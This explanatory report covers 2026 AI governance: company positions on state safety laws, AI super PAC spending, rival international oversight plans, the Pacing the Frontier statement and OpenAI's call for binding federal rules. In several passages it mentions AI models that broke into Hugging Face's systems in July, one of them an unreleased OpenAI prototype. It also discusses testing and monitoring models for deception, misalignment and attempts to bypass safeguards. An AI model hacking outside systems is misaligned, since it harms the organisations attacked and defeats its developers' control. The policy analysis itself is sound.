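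By June 2026 OpenAI supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 by name (OpenAI, 2026), though in March 2025 it had asked the White House for relief from such laws. In July Lehane cited all three as the beginnings of a national standard. He argued that states could build one by passing laws that mirrored each other, which he called "reverse federalism" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). OpenAI still wanted federal law to preempt the state laws, but now only once Congress had passed a comprehensive framework. Anthropic had held much the same position in 2025.

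Lehane set limits on this support, listing published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the essentials and warning that anything more risked "policy creep". He also wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI would presumably have opposed a state that wanted to test or block models itself, although the company later endorsed four more California bills.

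OpenAI risked little by praising SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because both were already law. Its support for SB 315 is better evidence that it was willing to accept binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported that bill while trade groups were criticising it over liability, standards and its effect on open-source work, according to the news aggregator Particle News. OpenAI may have expected Congress to replace the law before the first audit in 2028, but it had no guarantee that this would happen.

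In the spring of that year, before it supported SB 315, OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. The shield would have applied if the developer hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. Anthropic opposed that bill. The two bills are compatible in principle, since one covers disclosure and the other liability, but a company that accepts audits while seeking a shield from lawsuits is offering much less than one that accepts both audits and liability.

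Google and Meta were less visible, but both belong to CCIA, which opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet took the same position, and two other industry groups opposed the bill outright. Assembly staff cautioned that some of these groups might not have had time to react to the last amendments. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after it became law.

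### Whose money it was

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's spending on Congress. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First campaigns for stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

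Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Some reports, including NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, attribute Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts to their firm. The NOTUS report also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, among the donors.

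None of these accounts names OpenAI itself as a donor, so the money was Brockman's, not the company's. Brockman has said that he and his wife gave to support American innovation and a constructive relationship between government and the technology industry. How separate his giving was from OpenAI is still open to question, because he runs the company with Altman and in 2025 Leading the Future wanted much of what OpenAI wanted. By June 2026 the two had diverged, with OpenAI praising the RAISE Act in the same month that a group funded by Brockman was trying to end the political career of the act's author. A donor doesn't choose a super PAC's targets, but Brockman could have objected publicly.

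Other money is harder to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

In February 2026 Anthropic donated $20 million of company money to Public First Action, which leads the Public First network and is a non-profit, not a super PAC. Anthropic (2026) explained that "vast resources" were going to organisations that opposed AI safeguards and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". It also opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, and wrote that good governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

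Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July. This time it said that transparency laws like those it had supported were no longer enough, and that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026). None of the three state laws goes that far. Neither gift could be used to influence an election.

The restriction matters less than it seems because money is interchangeable. If Public First Action had planned to spend $15 million of its general funds on public education, a $20 million gift reserved for education would let it move that $15 million to its super PACs. The group said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift was up to a quarter of the total.

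In May, Amodei personally gave the Public First super PAC $1 million that it could spend on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic also has an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and each can legally give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

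Meta used company money directly and concentrated on state elections. It put $20 million into a California super PAC in 2025, set up a national super PAC called the American Technology Excellence Project, and by February 2026 planned to spend $65 million in the states. Meta argued that inconsistent state rules would hold back American AI. The usual totals for AI campaign spending leave out Meta's state spending because they cover only congressional races.

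### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice choose the winner. Leading the Future made him its first big target because of the RAISE Act. Some of its advertisements instead attacked his past work at Palantir, although Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, helped to fund the group.

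The attacks made Bores better known. In March, a poll for Public First Action, which supported him, put him at 20%, one point ahead of fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Leading the Future had by then spent $1.95 million against him. A one-point lead in a supporter's poll is weak evidence that he was ahead, but it shows he was competitive.

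By June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Sataua puts total outside spending at more than $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second to Lasher.

Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so higher spending doesn't clearly explain the result. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher, the winner. Including that money, groups spent about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher, and $15 million for Bores. Lasher was also the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler.

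Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a defeat for AI regulation either. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that it would frighten other candidates away from the issue. Bores warned during the race that the spending would deter lawmakers (Newsday, 2026), but afterwards he told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Pritzker signed the strictest of the three state laws 13 days after the primary.

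Public First's backers had also lost. Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed SB 53, told Fortune (2026) that the backers had wanted to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections.

### November 2026

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores. They then became cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future held $34 million in cash and was spending mostly on safe seats that its candidates would have won anyway.

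Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs on its side put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

| Race | Who spent | Sum and purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's side | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
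| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Conceded |
| Florida 25th, House | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida 25th, House | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th, House | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd, House | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost in November |
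| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Public First called election night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though several of its own candidates had lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes Colorado as the clearest win for the Anthropic-backed side. Most of the losing candidates on both sides were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, and voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The results reflect party support and electricity prices more than opinions on safety frameworks, which few voters had heard of.

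AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Stan also reports that Altman, whose company's president was one of the group's largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

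## The 2026 proposals for an international standards body

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman told an AI summit in New Delhi that "the world may need something like an IAEA", almost three years after OpenAI first proposed one. He wanted a body that could respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had thought AI might outperform experts in most fields within ten years. Altman now thought early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away. He also warned that concentrating the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

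By the end of July, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for overseeing frontier AI. The plans differ most on whether anyone could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's two proposals that summer, one to Congress and one to an international audience, are hard to reconcile on that point.

### The G7 lunch

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take frontier models off the market without a new AI law. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios reported that Anthropic spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch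 its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted.

Five days after the order, the heads of the G7 governments had lunch in Évian, France, with AI executives including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Altman suggested a forum, possibly led by the US, that would set global standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

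Chris Lehane of OpenAI said afterwards that governments and companies were "coalescing" around the idea. He hoped that standards would lead to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models" for the countries taking part. That was an attractive offer to governments that had just seen Washington cut off two of those models. It also suited OpenAI, which would lose foreign customers if Washington cut off its products too, so the forum had a commercial purpose as well as a safety one.

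Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. G20 leaders created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national regulators. It cannot impose rules on them, so Carney was describing something weaker than an agency with inspectors.

Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Amodei asked them to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules, and Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that worked closely with other democracies. The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, including one on children's safety online. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions of supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, but no decision to create a forum.

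### Altman's forum and the 2023 agency

Altman proposed in the Financial Times on 1 July that the US lead a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He modelled it on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

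| | OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 | Altman's forum of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | An international authority, with no country in charge | The United States |
| Who may join? | Not stated, but it would cover any project above the threshold | Countries and companies that follow the rules |
| Who inspects? | The authority, which could also require audits | Experts would analyse models, but their powers of inspection are unclear |
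| What happens to violators? | Possible limits on deployment, but no stated penalties | They lose access to models and markets |
| Where does China stand? | Not mentioned | Outside, unless it accepts standards set under US leadership |

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had left open why a country would obey. Altman now answered with much the same incentive that Ho and colleagues had suggested in 2023.

Losing access would hurt some countries much more than others. If American frontier models were worth 10 to a country with no AI developers of its own, and a free Chinese model were worth 7, expulsion from the forum would set the country back by 3. It might then break any rule that would set it back by more than 3 to follow. China has its own models and would lose less, and a frontier developer can't lose access to a model it built. The threat of expulsion is therefore strongest against the countries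 least able to build dangerous AI.

To restrain a developer, the forum would have to close markets to it. Only governments can do that, so each member would need a national law against selling uncertified models. Altman wrote that the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs", which would require the US to have such a law too.

SiliconANGLE called enforcement "the open question", because companies train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant. Belfield's answer is that inspectors could count chips and electricity instead, but countries would have to admit them, most importantly the US and then China.

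Altman had been contrasting democracies with authoritarian governments since at least July 2024, when he called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). Lehane described the forum at Évian as a place for "the different democratic countries". China has its own project, a World AI Cooperation Organization with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, Tanner and colleagues report.

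Altman also cited the IAEA as evidence that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together, since it began work while the US and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. The Soviet Union was a founding member, so the precedent supports inviting China from the start. Amodei has proposed something closer to a group of democracies that hopes China will join later.

According to the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited by Tanner and colleagues, the US accounts for about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15%. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover about 90% of that computing power. A forum without China could cover at most about 85%, and it would leave out the country that American developers most often give as their reason for not slowing down.

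### What OpenAI asked Congress for

A month before Altman's article, OpenAI had published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page plan for a federal law. The plan offered much more than the company's March 2025 proposal to the White House, which called for voluntary testing. Congress would adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, including publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents and undergoing annual outside audits. CAISI, the federal testing body, would then get a formal role.

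OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and give it access to classified computers. "Once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend changes.

The agency's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI hadn't finished by a deadline set in law, for example because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

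An analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that how much this requirement would bind OpenAI depends on CAISI's capacity. Suppose the law allowed 30 days for each evaluation and CAISI could complete two a month. If five developers each released a new model every two months, they would submit 30 models a year and CAISI could evaluate 24. The developers could release the other six without a government evaluation. A company that disliked the process could also avoid evaluations by lobbying Congress to keep CAISI's budget small.

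Without the deadline, a slow or understaffed agency could hold up every release indefinitely, which would amount to a licensing system that nobody had voted for. Congress could let CAISI extend the deadline when early tests show signs of serious danger, but OpenAI didn't propose that.

The blueprint is less clear about why OpenAI wanted to keep CAISI out of release decisions. It argued for building up a new agency gradually and for releasing models in stages, so that developers can learn from each release. Dean Ball, who was working for OpenAI by late July, welcomed the plan because he thought a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests was less likely to turn into a licensing regime. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, predicted that the national security agencies would step in if a test result was alarming enough, whether or not they had legal authority. The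 order against Anthropic's models, issued ten days after the blueprint, made this prediction look reasonable.

Publishing CAISI's findings would also have some effect, because if a company released a model despite a public government warning, plaintiffs would quote that warning in later lawsuits. OpenAI wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility", although a few months earlier it had backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits over mass deaths. The bill's protection was conditional, so OpenAI could argue that it wasn't a blanket safe harbor.

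The threat of a lawsuit deters companies least from causing the largest disasters. In 2023, Altman told senators that a regulator should be able to take away a company's licence. In 2026, he thought the models were much closer to superintelligence, but OpenAI wanted the regulator only to give advice.

The blueprint would also override state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks once the federal framework is "in place". This improves on OpenAI's 2025 request for preemption without a federal law to replace the state ones. But the framework could be in place before it works, because there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one, and most of the outside assessors the blueprint relies on don't exist.

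The analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could pass the quick parts, above all preemption, years before the slow parts were ready, which would remove state laws before the federal system could function. "Severe risk" and "critical safety incident" also need definitions. Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

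Zvi thought the blueprint could be the basis of an acceptable deal, but only with much stronger enforcement. He considered million-dollar fines useless at this scale. He also worried that Congress would weaken the plan further, and that a federal government that disliked the law could choose not to enforce it. State attorneys general can enforce the existing state laws even when the federal government isn't interested.

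The blueprint's one firm ban applies to buyers and would bar federal agencies from using frontier AI systems on government devices unless the systems had "undergone a recognized safety evaluation". As worded, the ban requires only that an evaluation take place, whatever the result.

The two OpenAI proposals therefore treat other countries and OpenAI differently. Under the Financial Times plan, a country that broke the rules could lose access to American models, while under the blueprint, OpenAI could release a model that US government testers had warned against. The plans would be consistent if the forum also certified American developers and the US kept uncertified models off its market. Lehane wrote on 15 July that federal legislation would be the foundation for the international effort, but the legislation OpenAI described includes no certification that a model could fail.

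### Amodei's power to block

Eight days after the blueprint, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed giving the government the power that OpenAI would have withheld. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and can ground it afterwards. Amodei wanted similar rules for frontier models.

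A qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release or reverse it. Either a federal agency or private organisations licensed and inspected by the government could do the testing. The second option is the "regulatory markets" idea that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020, before Clark co-founded Anthropic.

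Amodei limited the blocking power to the four dangers and wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days later the Commerce Department restricted his company's models without any agreed procedure. The episode partly supports his argument, because it shows that the government will act even without a proper legal process and that having one would be better. It also gives critics of his plan a reason to worry about giving officials more of this power.

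Anthropic had opposed the first version of SB 1047 in 2024 and then campaigned for transparency laws that couldn't block a model's release. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have required the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance work while the policy left out bigger risks. By 2026, he wrote, "the risks are clearly here".

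This account is reasonable, though a company that had earlier found strict rules inconvenient might say the same. The timing gives the account some support, because Amodei asked for the power to block models when Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the world and was preparing to sell shares, so a blocked release would have cost it a great deal. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic may therefore have endorsed the rule because a company risks little by supporting one that won't pass soon.

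Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, which weakens that accusation, but testing would still cost a new frontier developer proportionally more than it would cost Anthropic.

Amodei's international plan was looser than his domestic one. Democracies would form a coalition, share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, but each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Membership would grow as the benefits became more attractive, ideally until the whole world had joined. No international inspector could overrule a member, so the plan's binding rules would come from each country's own laws.

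Amodei's proposal is easier to test than a world agency because Congress could pass his testing law without a treaty, and he didn't ask it to wait for one. A company that supports a binding domestic rule can't answer every bill by saying that another level of government should act first.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published a third plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July, after months of briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

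The AI version would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class". Scores would replace the usual threshold of computing power, which can miss models that reach the same ability with less computing. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass their safeguards.

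The developers would help to write the first tests. Later the body would build its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model would have to pass before being sold in the US, including foreign models and those that anyone could download. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

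The voluntary stage would add only a little to what already existed. Trump's executive order of 2 June had invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, and had ruled out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't explain what the government should do with that access beyond deciding which models the order covers. Hassabis's body would give the testers a defined task.

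The mandatory stage would matter much more because it would let a regulator keep a model off the American market. But Hassabis gave no date for it and didn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough. FINRA has power because US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. Until Congress passed a similar law for AI, a developer could ignore the standards body without legal penalty.

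Industry funding is another concern, because developers would be paying the people who judged their models. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board. He also argued for industry funding because the body would need large computers and researchers whom the developers would otherwise hire.

The proposal was unusually popular with competitors. Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed it, Fortune (2026) reported, and Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Jack Clark called it "excellent". Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, and within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Rivals may have supported the plan on its merits, or because its first stage involved nothing they weren't already doing.

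| | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's agency | Altman's forum | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models? | CAISI, with private assessors for periodic reviews | A government agency or licensed private testers | Not settled | An industry-funded body working with federal agencies |
| Would testing be compulsory? | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Yes | Only for those who want access | At first no, later yes |
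| Could it stop a release? | No | Yes, for four kinds of risk | Only if members closed their markets | Yes, in the US, after the voluntary stage |
| Would it apply outside the US? | No, though democracies would share methods | Through similar laws in allied countries | Yes, for members | Only to foreign models sold in the US |

Axios summarised the disagreement as one about whether the government should be the sole final referee. The date when the body could start blocking models is at least as important. A body that may one day have that power could eventually resemble the FAA or stay voluntary permanently, and developers would have ample opportunity to lobby over the outcome.

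All these plans focus on the release of a model, but some of the worst risks may come earlier. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so a rule about release would not have covered it. OpenAI's blueprint addresses this gap more directly than the others, because its periodic outside assessments would cover powerful models that a company uses only internally. The assessors would report their findings to CAISI, but CAISI still couldn't order the company to stop.

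### The offer and its price

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published the same day as Altman's article, Tom Wheeler argued that the executives had suggested, perhaps unintentionally, a way for democracies to govern them. He thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid different rules in every country. He called this concern legitimate but said governments should ask for something in return.

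Wheeler's conditions were that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards be enforceable. He argued that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He feared that standards limited to technical matters would solve the companies' problem while letting governments appear to be doing something.

His examples came from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force can't fine a country, but it can put one on a blacklist, and banks around the world then treat that country's transactions as risky. An international committee agreed on the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital, and national regulators enforce them against their own banks.

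Altman's forum resembles the task force because both rely mainly on exclusion. But a blacklist works when a country needs the world's banks and has no good substitute for them. The Basel model would suit frontier developers better, because it would make each government responsible for the companies in its own territory. It would also require the US to give a regulator real power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a step the blueprint avoided and Amodei accepted.

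Wheeler wanted the standards to cover much more than catastrophes, including competition, app developers' access to models and computing power, and audits of how companies behave. Executives who proposed a narrow body for dangerous models might well reject a broad one. Arguments over competition policy could also delay a government's rules on biological weapons. Still, his test is useful for judging the offer made at Évian, and the G7 leaders didn't take it up. OpenAI returned to the subject in September with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, after its position on binding rules had begun to change.

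### Pacing the Frontier

Anthropic had raised a more radical possibility on 4 June, two days after OpenAI's blueprint. Clark and Marina Favaro, who runs Anthropic's research institute, wrote that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development. Developers would need a way to check that their rivals had slowed, so that nobody could secretly get ahead during the pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI's view at the time was that governments, rather than any single company, should set the pace of AI development.

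Employees of both companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published seven weeks later, on 28 July. It warned that AI research could soon become automated and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

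*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that the statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The count soon reached 1,224. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi) lists many senior OpenAI signatories, but not Altman. He told reporters that his company had helped shape the language and that he had discussed "the need to pace" AI with the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

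| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because they rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn and an early count of signatures. About 96% of the three companies' employees hadn't signed, though many of them don't work on AI research, and some may not have heard of the statement before it appeared.

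The careful wording helped attract signatures because a person could support building the tools without thinking that anyone would need them. Dean Ball, who signed for OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent".

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, thought the signatories were "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it at once. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Zvi agreed with Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

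The inspection tools remain undefined. In one approach, which MIRI has worked on, an inspector would rerun part of a declared training run and check that the results matched. This is possible because a computer can reproduce a model's calculations exactly if the developer records enough detail. The method resembles the IAEA's basic safeguards, which check what a state has declared. It would do little to find an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would need a separate way to track chips.

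### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, dismissed the statement, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists this as one of three common objections, along with concerns about China and the charge that large developers wanted to protect their position.

Most of the signatories can't stop a company, because they are employees who don't set its strategy. The executives' defenders reply that a developer slowing down alone would only lose ground to less careful rivals. Experts told Nolan that developers want neutral verification backed by governments, so that everyone has to follow the same rules at the same time. Geoff Penington, a researcher at OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle.

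But the executives have somewhat more freedom than this suggests. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training. This showed that a company can stop for a while when it is worried enough, though a short pause sets it back far less than a long one. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Sinofsky's complaint applies most strongly to a company that made that promise, withdrew it and then asked governments for help in slowing down.

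Critics of the large developers suspected them of trying to "raise the drawbridge" behind them. The statement itself would not create a barrier to competitors, since it includes no call for licences or tests. A later slowdown might, depending on its design, which nobody had yet written. If governments froze progress at every company, the current leaders would stay ahead. If they limited only the most advanced models, smaller developers could keep improving until they reached the limit, which would narrow the lead of the companies that had asked for the slowdown.

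The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American developers paced themselves. The signatories had partly accepted this point by asking for an international effort, and Ball suggested that an agreement could begin with just the US and China. The signatories were asking for help from the Trump administration, which had so far opposed international AI governance, arguing that it would hobble the US against China.

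Meta's leaders were publicly divided. On the day chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values" and complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta had joined the lunch at Évian, but Zuckerberg had not yet published a plan of his own. Axios had heard he was writing one.

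## OpenAI's call for mandatory rules and the bills in Congress, September to December 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules on the AI industry and urged it to act before the end of the session, even if the result wasn't the law OpenAI would have written. For most of 2025 the company had argued for voluntary testing and against state laws, and its June blueprint had only partly reversed that position. By early December members of Congress had proposed several laws that would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market, but developers had said very little about which ones they would accept.

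### What OpenAI asked for

Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", meaning rules that apply to a model because of what it can do. OpenAI had argued nearly the opposite in Brussels in 2022, saying that risk depends on how customers use a model.

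Most of the duties on Lehane's list came from the June blueprint, including common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He also wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that people didn't intend or had forbidden. If a model under development broke into another organisation's systems, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. The rules would cover only the handful of companies building the most capable systems, not start-ups or researchers working far from the frontier.

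The Euronews headline *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) is fair if compared with OpenAI's position in March 2025, when it told the White House that testing should be optional. Lehane's post only partly returned to the position Altman took before the Senate in 2023, because it didn't ask for licences.

Lehane explained the timing by pointing to the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier after delaying it over cybersecurity concerns. He also cited research in which AI agents did some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that called for "extreme caution". He didn't name the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had called "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).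 The written notice he proposed would have covered that break-in, which SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI hadn't backed some of them before. It had reconsidered, he wrote, because of the "recent jump in capabilities". The endorsements cost the company little. The legislature had already passed all four, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before. The four bills cover different subjects:

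- SB 813 sets up a process for designating organisations that are qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 makes AI auditors register, and sets standards for their independence and transparency.
- AB 1864 makes companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, follow federal screening standards.
- SB 1119 requires age checks, audits and parental controls for chatbots that children use as companions.

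Only SB 1119 would directly burden a company like OpenAI, and Lehane noted that OpenAI already had several of the protections it calls for.

### Does the list ask for anything new?

Stanciuc points out that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. OpenAI's list supports this, because the company was already doing most of what it asked Congress to require, or would soon have to under another law.

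| What Lehane wanted federal law to require | What OpenAI already did or owed |
|---|---|
| Common tests for the most capable models | It had submitted GPT-6 Astra to the voluntary federal review |
| Independent assessments | Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
| Incident reports | California required some, and OpenAI was writing a broader reporting framework |
| Monitoring for misaligned behaviour | It had begun monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning |
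| Written notice to an organisation that a model has hacked | It had disclosed the July break-in publicly |
| Shared measures of progress towards self-improvement | It was publishing its own research on this |

Stanciuc also lists mandatory alignment tests before deployment among the requests. Lehane said OpenAI had introduced such a test for Astra before letting more of its own staff use the model, but he didn't ask Congress to require one. The EU's AI Act already obliged OpenAI to evaluate its most advanced models and report serious incidents, so several of the proposed American duties would have been familiar.

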